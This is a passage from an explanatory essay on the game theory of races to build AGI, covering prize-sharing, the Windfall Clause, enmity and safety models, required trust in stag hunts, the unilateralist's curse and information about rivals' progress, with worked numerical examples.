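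Nobody could collect such a penalty after an extinction. Tan therefore proposes that the developer put up the money in advance, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and lose it if the AGI is deployed without an independent safety certificate. His formula doesn't quite match this plan, since it includes the penalty only if the AGI turns out catastrophic. If uncertified deployment always triggered the penalty, 10 would be enough in the example. Tan admits that no state or company could post collateral equal to twice the cost of global ruin, but any amount raises the threshold somewhat. He also warns that a developer might willingly forfeit the money to gain dominance.

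The other remedy is to give the follower a larger share of the prize. If the two split it equally, being first has no advantage, and each developer can ask simply whether deployment is worthwhile. The smallest share that closes the suicide region is:

s* = qK/(I + 2qK)

With q = 50%, I = 1 and K = 10, the required share is 5/11, or about 45%. Developers then deploy only once V reaches 22, as they do under the penalty of 20, but each now expects 0 at that point instead of −5. The required share is 25% if K is 1 and 49.5% if K is 100, so a very severe catastrophe requires an almost equal split. Smaller shares have little effect. A follower's share of 10% raises the threshold only from 2 to 2.5, and a share of 30% raises it to 5.

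## Whether a share in safe AGI is enough

Rivals would have to agree on an equal split of the prize and then enforce it. A more hopeful argument is that they already share an interest in safety, because the loser of the race still gains if the winner's AGI is safe. The loser might get new medicines and cheaper goods, and would at least stay alive. On this view, rivals should help one another with safety even while they compete.

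The physicist Max Tegmark argues that a company that loses the race to AGI is clearly better off if the winner controls its AGI than if machines that nobody controls take over the Earth. He would therefore suspect a company of lying if it claimed to have a plan for controlling AGI but didn't want competitors to see it.

The argument requires only that L is greater than −K, which is true for anyone who would rather lose than suffer a catastrophe. But a developer can want its rival's AGI to be safe and still be unwilling to slow down, and even giving away a safety method can have drawbacks.

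### When to give a rival a safety method

Suppose that two developers have equal chances of arriving first, that W and K are both 10, and that L is 2. Each system has a 20% risk of catastrophe. One developer then finds a method that halves this risk. Its expected payoffs are:

- Keeping the method secret: 1/2 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10) + 1/2 × (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10) = 3.8
- Giving it to the rival: 1/2 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10) + 1/2 × (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10) = 4.4

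Giving the method away is better by 0.6, so Tegmark is right in this case. But the method may also save the rival months of work or improve its product. For example, training a chatbot on human feedback curbs harmful answers and makes the chatbot more useful. The developer then has to weigh the benefit of a safer rival against the greater chance that the rival wins.

| Payoff when the rival builds safe AGI (L) | Gain from giving the method away | Not worthwhile if it raises the rival's chance of winning by more than |
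|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.9 | 50 points |
| 2 | 0.6 | 8 points |
| −9 | 0.05 | 0.3 points |

With L = 8, the developer should give the method away even if this makes the rival certain to win. With L = −9, losing is still slightly better than catastrophe, but the developer should keep the method if sharing it would speed up the rival by more than a tiny amount. So the size of the loser's share matters even for this modest kind of cooperation.

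### How enmity affects safety

It matters more when developers choose how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this choice with several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

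A team gets 1 if it builds safe AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the teams' "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the common notation, enmity is (W − L)/(W + K).

| W | L | K | Enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 6 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2 | 100 | 0.07 |

Enmity falls when the loser's payoff rises or the catastrophe gets worse. K cancels in Tan's model but not here, because here each team chooses how dangerous its own system will be.

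The maximum capability, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that abandons safety altogether can make up for the largest possible gap in capability if μ is 1, but only a tenth of that gap if μ is 10.

The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. Suppose first that none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Each extra win is worth s × e, the difference between winning and losing. But lowering safety also adds danger in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added danger balance when s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if this value is 1 or more.

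If every team knows every team's capability, the leading team takes just enough risk to stop the second team from overtaking it. Suppose it leads by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the second team can draw level only by dropping to 0.2, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.2. Losing is worth 0.5 × 0.4, which is also 0.2, so the second team has no reason to try. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so halving enmity doubles the safety level unless it reaches that maximum.

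In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so the least capable teams take the greatest risks.

With μ = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
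| **Two teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Two teams, e = 0.1** | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| **Five teams, e = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Five teams, e = 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| **Five teams, e = 0.1** | 0% | 40% | 22% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, which supports the shared-benefit argument, but the reduction can be small. When each of two teams knows only its own capability, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.1 still leaves a 39% risk, and the formula gives 33% even as enmity approaches zero. With enmity that low, a team hardly minds losing to an equally careful rival. But if it were more careful than its rival expected, it could lose to a less capable rival, which would also be less careful.

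Adding teams usually increases the danger, but more teams can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only teams of low capability take risks here, and the best of five teams is less likely to be one of them than the best of two.

Armstrong and colleagues stress that ignorance is safest, and call their result an information hazard, meaning that knowledge does harm. Whether it does depends on what the teams would otherwise believe. *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that in other researchers' models, some developers neglect safety because they overestimate a rival, and others give up when they learn they are far behind. Better information would make the race safer in both cases.

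### How large a transfer has to be

Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging rival projects. The winner could also pay the loser, and RAND's model shows how large the payment would have to be.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with W = 10, L = 2, x = 0.3 and c = 1, the first-mover gain was 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If the winner transfers t of its payoff to the loser, the gap between them shrinks by 2t, because the winner's payoff falls by t and the loser's rises by t. The first-mover gain becomes 0.2 × (8 − 2t). This is less than the harm of 1 from racing when t is above 1.5.

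| Payment from winner to loser | First-mover gain | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.6 | 6.6 | 6 | 5 | 3.4 |
| **2** | 0.8 | 5.8 | 6 | 5 | 4.2 |
| **4** | 0 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

A payment of 2 produces a stag hunt. A payment of 4 gives both sides equal shares and removes the first-mover gain. Holding back is then better than racing if the rival holds back, and no worse if the rival races.

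Evenly matched developers neither gain nor lose from the payment on average, since each is as likely to receive it as to pay it. A clear leader is harder to persuade. If it would win 90% of the time, a payment of 2 lowers its expected prize from 9.2 to 7.6. It would rather race than give up 1.6 to avoid a harm of 1.

Developers who see little danger in racing need a larger payment. The payment has to exceed 2.75 if they put the harm from racing at 0.5 instead of 1, and 3.75 if they put it at 0.1. Small shares have little effect in Tan's model too.

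L can also rise without any agreement. Abraham and colleagues note that China may be focusing on spreading AI through its economy, while the United States focuses on the most advanced models. If most of the benefit comes from using AGI, and the winner lets others use it, W − L may already be small. In the example, if W stays at 10, L has to rise from 2 to above 5 to produce a stag hunt.

The build-or-pause model gives a different answer, because its cutoff for a stag hunt, W/(W + K), does not depend on L. Take W = 10, L = 2, K = 10 and a 40% risk of catastrophe:

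| | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No sharing** | 2 | 0 | −0.4 | −2.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **L rises to 6 and W stays at 10** | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.4 | Deadlock |
| **The winner pays the loser 4, so W and L are both 6** | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | Holding back dominates |

Raising the loser's payoff, L, without changing the winner's, W, leaves the cutoff at 50%. It also makes joint racing more attractive, so both developers now prefer a race with a 40% risk of catastrophe to a pause. A payment from the winner to the loser reduces W, which lowers the cutoff to 37.5%.

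In RAND's model, one side still comes second when both hold back, so a higher L makes holding back less frightening. Nobody comes second when both hold back in the build-or-pause model, so building alone becomes less tempting only if a developer would win less.

A promise that everyone will benefit from AGI, whoever builds it, can therefore make a race less intense when nobody can stop it, but may encourage developers to go ahead with building AGI when they could have stopped.

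Paying the losers might also draw weaker teams into the race, unless developers that stay out are paid too. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, found that only the most competitive teams take part when the winner takes everything.

### The Windfall Clause

The best-known proposal for sharing the prize is the Windfall Clause, under which an AI company signs a binding promise to donate part of its profits if they ever become enormous. It would not pay rivals directly. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) suggests a threshold of about 1% of the world's economic output, which is more than a trillion dollars a year. The amount owed would depend on the company's profits as a share of that output.

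Their main aims were to compensate people who lose their jobs and to limit inequality. They argue that American company law allows such a promise because its expected cost to shareholders is low, since the company pays only in the unlikely event of a windfall. A company might also gain goodwill from employees, customers and governments. Yelizarova, in *Windfall Trust*, describes a follow-up project to design a body that would hold the money for all of humanity and start by paying a basic income to the poorest people.

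In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) tested whether the clause would also make a race safer. They added it to the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, mostly in the version where every firm knows all the firms' capabilities during the race. The winner gives away a fixed share of its prize, and every firm places some value on what the donation achieves. Because the clause binds whichever firm wins, the difference between winning and losing is smaller for each firm.

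One of their main examples has two firms, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, which fits W = 10, L = 0 and K = 10 in the common notation. Without a clause, the risk of catastrophe is 23% and each firm expects a payoff of 1.6. If both promise the entire windfall, neither gains by winning, so they can choose full safety. Each firm's payoff is then only the value it places on the donation. Signing is worthwhile for a firm if it values giving away a prize of 10 at more than 1.6.

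The clause is more attractive when the race is more dangerous. With five firms and the other figures unchanged, the risk without a clause is 45% and each firm's expected payoff is −3.4. A rival's victory is worth 0 to a firm, and in this case the firm would sign even if it valued the donation at somewhat less than that.

A promise made before the firms know their capabilities has to cover the whole windfall to guarantee full safety, because the two best firms might turn out to be almost equally capable. Firms that sign after learning their capabilities can promise less. Suppose the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 60%, and the firms would value a donation of the whole prize at 4. A promise of 49% is then enough for full safety. The leader's expected payoff rises from 2 to 7.1, because it no longer has to take risks to stay ahead. The second firm's expected payoff rises from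 −4 to 2. But a leader so far ahead that it already takes no risks would only lose by signing.

Bova and colleagues conclude that firms often gain from a clause that guarantees full safety. The result is encouraging but relies on some generous conditions. If each firm knows only its own capability, the formula still leaves a risk of about 8% as the promised share approaches 100%. The model also allows only one winner, and Bova and colleagues leave competitors other than firms for later research.

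Every competitor has to sign as well. A firm that refuses would still benefit from the others' greater care, and would keep its whole prize if it won. Bova and colleagues therefore propose that the clause take effect only once all the firms have joined, which lets any one of them block it. One firm's refusal also matters in Polborn's model (*Competitively Irresponsible*, 2025), where the most reckless player alone determines which levels of risk are stable, so an agreement that satisfies everyone else achieves nothing.

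Promising to share a windfall also becomes more expensive as the windfall seems more likely. A company that thinks a windfall is very unlikely can promise most of it at little expected cost, but one that expects to build AGI within a few years, and whose investors are paying for that hope, would be giving up much of its value.

### Promises a winner could break

Bova and colleagues call an early promise to share the prize credible because firms rarely want to withdraw as they learn who is ahead. Withdrawing would bring back the dangerous race. But a firm that has won safely no longer has this reason to keep its promise. It has already benefited from its rivals' restraint, and it would keep the whole prize if it refused to pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might even become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

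An ordinary court might not deter a developer much either. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's essay on English law, describes the choice facing a developer close to a windfall. The developer can pay, say, 10% of its future profits above some level, or break the contract, which will usually be cheaper because it brings only a chance of having to pay that much plus legal fees.

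The chance of paying may be low because English courts ignore losses they consider "remote speculation". Until AGI arrives, a judge may find it outlandish that one company could earn more than 1% of the world's output. A court can sometimes order a party to do what it promised, but not if the promise was a pure gift. The developer might also sell its technology to an innocent buyer, and the court would then protect that buyer's contract.

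The essay suggests letting a panel of experts estimate the losses, or promising a special class of company shares instead of money, because courts are more willing to order someone to hand over something unique. Its author considers none of these remedies foolproof.

Doubt about whether the winner will pay weakens the incentive even during the race. In the RAND example, the expected payment has to exceed 1.5. If the winner promises to pay 2, developers must think it more than 75% likely to keep the promise. If it promises an equal split, which is a payment of 4, they need only think it more than 37.5% likely. A more generous promise can therefore work despite more doubt, provided that its generosity doesn't make the winner more likely to break it.

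### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader could instead compensate its rival in instalments during the race. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model two states, one of which is ahead. In each round, a state can fund research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might be the breakthrough that ends the race. From then on, the winner gains and the loser suffers.

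In this bargain, the state that is behind stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, the race resumes for good. The state that is behind gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research. The leader is sure to win, and both states suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

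The loser gets no share of the final prize, since the leader keeps the last discovery to itself. It accepts a share of the ordinary benefits of AI instead. Whether both sides want the bargain depends on how valuable those ordinary benefits are:

- If they are small, a state that is far enough behind gives up racing, sometimes without being offered anything.
- If they are moderate, the gap may have to be neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.
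- If they are very large, no bargain works, because both states want the discoveries too much.

In one numerical example, the bargain works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the other state would rather try to catch up. With a lead of three or more, the leader feels safe enough to stop sharing.

High stakes can help developers cooperate. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 per round to 1, the example bargain fails at every gap, because the leader no longer fears defeat enough to make concessions in exchange for certainty. In RAND's one-off game, by contrast, a worse payoff for second place makes restraint harder.

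Paying a rival not to race often works less well than sharing technology with it. If the leader pays its rival to stop research, the gap between them grows with every discovery the leader makes. Eventually the rival is too far behind to be a threat, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The rival foresees this and refuses the deal, or starts racing before the payments stop. A single large payment fails too, since the rival can take the money and race anyway. Sharing technology keeps the rival close enough to punish the leader if it stops sharing. In some cases, though, only cash works.

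Stafford and Trager find that some bargains hold even if the leader cannot see whether its rival is doing secret research. Bargains are more likely to hold when the breakthrough is many rounds away or when accidents are likely or damaging, because the rival can then expect to lose more from secret research than it gains.

The paper's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of weapons. Other countries, some of them capable of building a bomb within a decade, objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them, and the final text included a commitment to share peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only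 nine have them.

The treaty shows that states will sometimes accept such a bargain, but its effect is hard to measure, partly because alliances also protected many states that gave up the bomb. Some of the studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. The leading powers also already had the bomb, whereas under a bargain over AGI, a state would have to stand aside while its rival acquired a decisive technology for the first time.

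### Prizes that rivals cannot divide

Bova and colleagues assume that the winner can divide its prize, whether that is profit, market share or economic power. Military dominance is harder to divide than profit, because a state that shares its dominance with a rival no longer dominates that rival.

In the RAND example, the winner's advantage is 8. If 6 of this is power and 2 is money, dividing the money equally reduces the gap to 6. The first-mover gain is then still 1.2, more than the harm of 1 from racing. The winner could compensate the loser for the difference in power by giving it the larger share of the money. But a winner with enough power to dominate the loser could also take the money back. A jointly owned project avoids this problem by sharing control of the AGI from the start, if the rivals trust each other enough to run one.

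Rivals may also disagree about what a good outcome is, and the loser may hate what the winner intends its AGI to do. One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggested that a loser whose rival shares many of its values would still see most of those values shape the future. The same discussion includes a warning that a winner's political enemies may fare worst of all in the short term. Two American companies may therefore have low enmity towards each other but high enmity towards a foreign government, whose enmity towards them may also be high.

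If a developer thinks that its rival's victory would mean permanent tyranny, it may set L close to −K. The benefits of a safe AGI then give it almost no reason to help its rival with safety. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success and so would want its rival's safety work to fail.

Even friendly rivals who split the prize equally have a reason to leave safety work to each other. Suppose two evenly matched developers face a 20% risk, and a research project costing 2 would lower it to 10% for whichever of them builds AGI. With W = 10, L = 2 and K = 10, the project raises each developer's expected payoff from 2.8 to 4.4, before counting its cost. Each gains 1.6, which is less than the project costs, so neither will pay for it alone, even though their combined gain of 3.2 exceeds the cost. Splitting the prize equally doesn't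 help, because each developer's average prize is 6 with or without the split. They would have to share the cost of the safety work as well as the benefits of AGI.

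## How much trust holding back requires

If rivals share the prize, their prisoner's dilemma may become a stag hunt. A stag hunt can still end in a race, because each developer does best by matching its rival. Abraham and colleagues note that in every version of their game, including the repeated ones, a country will want to accelerate if it believes its rival will. Holding back is therefore a developer's best choice only if its rival is likely enough to do the same, so the developer needs to know what probability is high enough.

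### Calculating required trust

Let b be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth bR + (1 − b)S, and racing is worth bT + (1 − b)P. Holding back is better when b(R − T) is greater than (1 − b)(P − S).

Each side of this comparison measures a mistake. R − T is what a developer loses by racing against a rival that holds back, and P − S is what it loses by holding back against a rival that races. Solving for b gives the lowest probability at which holding back is worthwhile:

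Required trust = (P − S)/((R − T) + (P − S))

In the RAND example with W = 10, L = 2, x = 0.3 and c = 3, the payoffs are R = 6, T = 4.6, P = 3 and S = 1.4. The required trust is 1.6/(1.4 + 1.6), or about 53%. A country should therefore hold back if it thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will, but race if it thinks the chance is 50%.

In RAND's model, P − S equals the first-mover gain, (½ − x)(W − L), and the two terms in the denominator add up to c, the harm from acceleration. The required trust is therefore (½ − x)(W − L)/c. With a first-mover gain of 1.6, the required trust is 80% if c is 2, 32% if c is 5 and 10% if c is 16. If c is 1, the formula gives 160%. No amount of trust is enough in that case because the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

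Trust can even make racing the better choice. In the game of chicken described earlier, with T = 6.6, R = 6, S = 3.4 and P = 3, a developer does better to hold back if it thinks its rival has less than a 40% chance of holding back, and to race if it thinks the chance is higher.

In the build-or-pause model, P − S is (1 − q)(W − L)/2 and R − T is qK − (1 − q)W. The table gives the required trust for W = 10, K = 90 and three values of the loser's payoff, L.

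| Probability of catastrophe | L = −90 | L = −10 | L = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **12%** | 96% | 81% | 69% |
| **15%** | 89% | 63% | 46% |
| **20%** | 80% | 44% | 29% |
| **30%** | 64% | 26% | 15% |

All twelve cases are stag hunts, because the cutoff in this model is a 10% risk whatever L is. But L greatly affects how much trust a developer needs. At a 20% risk, raising L from −10 to 0 lowers the required trust from 44% to 29%, while a developer that thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe (L = −90) needs 80%. A better outcome for the loser can therefore help developers to hold back even where it doesn't change the type of game.

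Roussel and colleagues call the stag hunt in their model "Trust". When speed is a strong advantage and the loser gets nothing, their formulas imply that holding back requires about 79% trust if a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, 48% if it is three times as bad, and 20% if it is five times as bad.

### Why slight doubt can start a race

In 1988, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a test for which of two stable outcomes is safer to aim for. If a player doesn't know what the other will do and gives each of the other's options a 50% chance, the choice with the higher expected value is "risk dominant". In a stag hunt, holding back is risk dominant when required trust is below 50%, and racing is when it is above 50%.

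By this test, racing is risk dominant in the RAND example with c = 3, even though each country would get 6 if both held back and only 3 if both raced. Holding back becomes risk dominant only when c is above 3.2, twice the first-mover gain. In the build-or-pause model with L = −10, the game becomes a stag hunt at a 10% risk, but racing remains risk dominant until the risk reaches about 18%.

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) illustrates the problem with two stag hunts. In both, joint cooperation pays 1, joint defection pays 0 and defecting alone pays −1. Cooperating alone pays −1 in the first game and −100 in the second. Cooperating is worthwhile only if a player is at least 33% confident that the other will cooperate in the first game, and 98% confident in the second.

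Doubt can also spread when the players are slightly unsure about the payoffs. Suppose the first-mover gain in RAND's model is 1.6, and two developers each estimate c, the harm from acceleration, knowing that the other's estimate may be slightly different.

1. A developer whose estimate is below 1.6 races whatever it expects its rival to do.
2. A developer whose estimate is 1.7 needs 94% trust. If it thinks there is more than a 6% chance that its rival's estimate is below 1.6, it races too.
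3. A developer whose estimate is 1.8 needs 89% trust, and now has to worry about rivals whose estimates are around 1.7 as well.

The same reasoning applies to higher estimates, up to 3.2. A developer at the edge of the group that races thinks its rival is equally likely to be on either side of that edge, so it can have at most 50% trust that the rival will hold back. Below 3.2, that isn't enough for it to hold back too. Two developers who both put the harm at about 3 would therefore race, even though each would hold back if it were sure the other would. Above 3.2, joint restraint can survive this doubt, but joint racing is also still stable.

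In *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games*, Carlsson and van Damme (1991) apply this kind of reasoning to games with any number of players. Trust is usually harder with more players. Suppose a developer needs 53% trust to hold back and has four rivals, any of whom could spoil joint restraint by racing. Even if each rival independently has an 85% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is only 52%, just short of what the developer needs.

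People don't follow the 50% rule exactly. Dal Bó and colleagues pooled data on 970 participants in eight earlier experiments, in which the players could not talk beforehand. People cooperated more often when cooperation was risk dominant. But in games with a required trust of between 50% and 90%, the share of players who cooperated in the eighth round ranged from 0% to 90%. Cooperation generally rose as required trust fell, so lowering required trust from 80% to 60% may be worthwhile even though racing is still risk dominant at 60%.

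### Five ways to make restraint easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists five factors that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, wrote it. Each factor corresponds to a term in the comparison between holding back and racing. The table starts from the RAND example, in which required trust is 53%, and changes one payoff at a time by 1.

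| Factor | What changes | Required trust |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust**: more confidence that others will cooperate | b rises | Still 53%, but easier to meet |
| **Shared upside**: mutual cooperation is worth more | R rises from 6 to 7 | 40% |
| **Low exposure**: cooperating alone costs less | S rises from 1.4 to 2.4 | 30% |
| **Low advantage**: exploiting a cooperator gains less | T falls from 4.6 to 3.6 | 40% |
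| **Shared downside**: mutual defection is worth less | P falls from 3 to 2 | 30% |

Most real measures change several payoffs at once. Askell and colleagues point out that if customers pay more for safe products, a careful company earns more whether or not its rivals are careful, which raises both R and S. Customers who pay less for unsafe products lower T and P.

The formula also shows that a penalty on racers alone lowers required trust more than an equally large harm to everyone. A fine of 1 on any developer that races lowers T and P, which reduces required trust from 53% to 20%. If the shared harm from acceleration rises by 1 instead, required trust falls only to 40%, because the harm also lowers S, the payoff for holding back alone.

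The five factors also affect one another. If a company learns that its rival has less to gain from racing, it has more reason to expect the rival to hold back, which makes its own restraint easier for the rival to predict. Askell and colleagues warn that the reverse can also happen, when each company sees the other losing trust and trusts it less in turn. They suggest correcting exaggerated beliefs about how much companies' interests conflict, working together on research problems, opening AI development to suitable oversight and rewarding companies that meet higher safety standards.

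They also mention a difficulty that the payoffs leave out. A company may fail to cooperate without deciding to, because it didn't foresee what would happen if it spent very little on safety. A developer that relies on its rival's restraint therefore has to trust the rival's competence as well as its intentions.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Developers might build AGI too soon even if they all wanted the same thing and none of them feared losing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. All the members care only about the common good, but each estimates independently and imperfectly whether the action is worthwhile. If the action is harmful, one member may overestimate its value enough to take it.

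For example, suppose building AGI now would be worth 10 to the world if the AGI is safe and −90 if it is catastrophic. Building is then worthwhile only if the risk is below 10%. The true risk is 15%, so building has an expected value of −5. Five developers estimate the risk at 8%, 12%, 15%, 18% and 22%. Their average is right, and four of the five hold back. But the developer with the 8% estimate calculates an expected value of +2 and builds AGI, believing this will benefit humanity.

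If each of N developers has a probability p of making this mistake, the probability that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 20%, the numbers are:

| Number of developers | Chance that somebody builds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

The curse is a bigger problem when developers are also rivals. In the build-or-pause model with L = −10, a developer that estimates the risk at 15% needs 63% trust to hold back. But if each of four others has a 20% chance of being too optimistic, the chance that they all hold back is only 41%. On these figures, a developer that thinks building AGI is a mistake might build it anyway, because it expects someone else to.

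Bostrom and colleagues give a possible example from nuclear physics. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might allow an enormous explosion, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. After war broke out, he decided that Germany would probably develop the idea, so he told colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too early to judge whether he was wrong to speak.

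Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could pool their evidence, or each could demand a wider margin before acting. The optimistic developer in the example should ask what it would believe about the risk if it learned that four equally capable developers had considered the question and held back. In one of their models, where estimates have a typical error of 1, the only person able to act should go ahead if the estimated benefit is above 0. If two people are able to act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four are, above 1.

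This rule can work without communication, but only if developers share similar starting assumptions and know roughly how many others could act. The model leaves out a commercial developer's motive to believe a low estimate. Developers also read much of the same research, so their errors are not fully independent. This makes it less likely that a single outlier will act, but more likely that everyone will make the same mistake.

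The curse also applies to vetoes. If an agreement needs every developer's signature, the developer with the lowest opinion of it can block it. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting without general consent. That defence seems strongest for actions that others can reverse, which would not include creating a catastrophic AGI.

### Knowing how close the rival is

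Information about a rival's progress can make a race either safer or more dangerous. It doesn't necessarily make developers trust each other more, because knowing a rival's progress is different from knowing its intentions.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the model from *Racing to the Precipice* to allow for luck. The state with the better performance, meaning its capability minus its safety level, no longer always wins. It is only more likely to win, and a parameter m, the "decisiveness" of the race, determines how much more likely. If the two performances are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with this probability:

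e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

A lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55% chance of winning if m, the decisiveness of the race, is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. A state gains little from cutting corners when m is low, so risk is usually higher in more decisive races.

As in the original model, each state may know neither state's capability, only its own, or both. The risk is never higher when states know neither capability than when they know only their own, because without knowing their own they can't tell whether they need to cut corners.

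When both capabilities are public, states that discover a wide gap between them compete less, but states that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. In most races the first effect is larger, so public information is safer than private information. Public information becomes riskier when the race is highly decisive and the states are bitter enough rivals. In a case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, this happens once m passes 6. High decisiveness alone isn't enough, since public information was safer at an enmity of 0.5 in the fully decisive race between two teams described earlier.

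The difference comes from how states respond to luck when they know they are level. If luck matters little, a small cut in safety could decide the race, so both make large cuts. As luck matters more, those cuts gain them less, and both quickly become more careful. States that don't know their rival's capability change their behaviour more slowly.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the four combinations with historical races:

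| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities are private** | South Africa's secret nuclear programme: low risk | The race for long-range missiles in the 1950s: high risk |
| **Capabilities are public** | The space race after Sputnik: high risk | Nuclear non-proliferation: low risk |

The missile race shows how secrecy can make the country that is ahead think it is behind. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to catch up. In 1961, when it had 40 missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had four. These four cases fit the theory, but they can't test it because they were selected.

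The best policy on openness may change during the race to AGI. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that races tend to become more decisive as they near the end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Allies were much surer of success and put speed ahead of safety. Openness about capabilities would therefore help most while the route to AGI is still unclear, and could become dangerous if two bitter rivals are nearly level at the end.

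A developer may also reveal its progress by warning people of a danger. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. The announcement helped others fix the flaws, but competitors also learned from it that Anthropic had a model able to find them. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish proof of a danger without directly revealing its progress. Its rival knows that advanced laboratories find such dangers more often, so it takes a warning as a sign that it may be falling behind. The rival may then speed up, even though it fully believes the warning.

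When a warning might lead a rival to speed up, advanced laboratories have the most to lose, so they stay silent more often. Paying laboratories to publish warnings produces more warnings, but it can also make the rival more likely to accelerate in response to each one. Over a range of payments in Ding's model, doubling a laboratory's total benefit from reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one leads the rival to accelerate, so warnings cause four times as many accelerations.

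Voluntary warnings still reduce the overall risk if a laboratory's only reward is a lower chance of a shared accident, because it will then publish only when the protection outweighs the extra danger from a faster rival. A laboratory that outsiders pay to publish may issue warnings that increase the overall risk. Ding finds that a confidential channel alongside public warnings can sharply reduce the chance that each public warning provokes a rival.

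## How repeated moves and monitoring can sustain restraint

In most of the games so far, each developer chooses only once. Real developers can change their pace every month and speed up if a rival breaks a promise to hold back. Because cheating today may leave a developer worse off later, restraint can be stable even in a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two developers play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with T = 7.5, R = 6 and P = 4 in every round. Each follows a "grim trigger" strategy, holding back until either one races and then racing forever. A developer that races first gains 1.5 in that round (T − R) but loses 2 in every later round (R − P). Racing first brings no net gain on average if the chance of another round is always at least (T − R)/(T − P), or about 43%.

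The threat fails if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so both race. They then have nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. Restraint is possible only if the game has an uncertain end or no end, and the players care enough about future rounds. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem.

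Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI arrives only once, which weakens the argument. Developers can't win the prize again in the next round, and they may be unable to punish a rival that cheats and succeeds.

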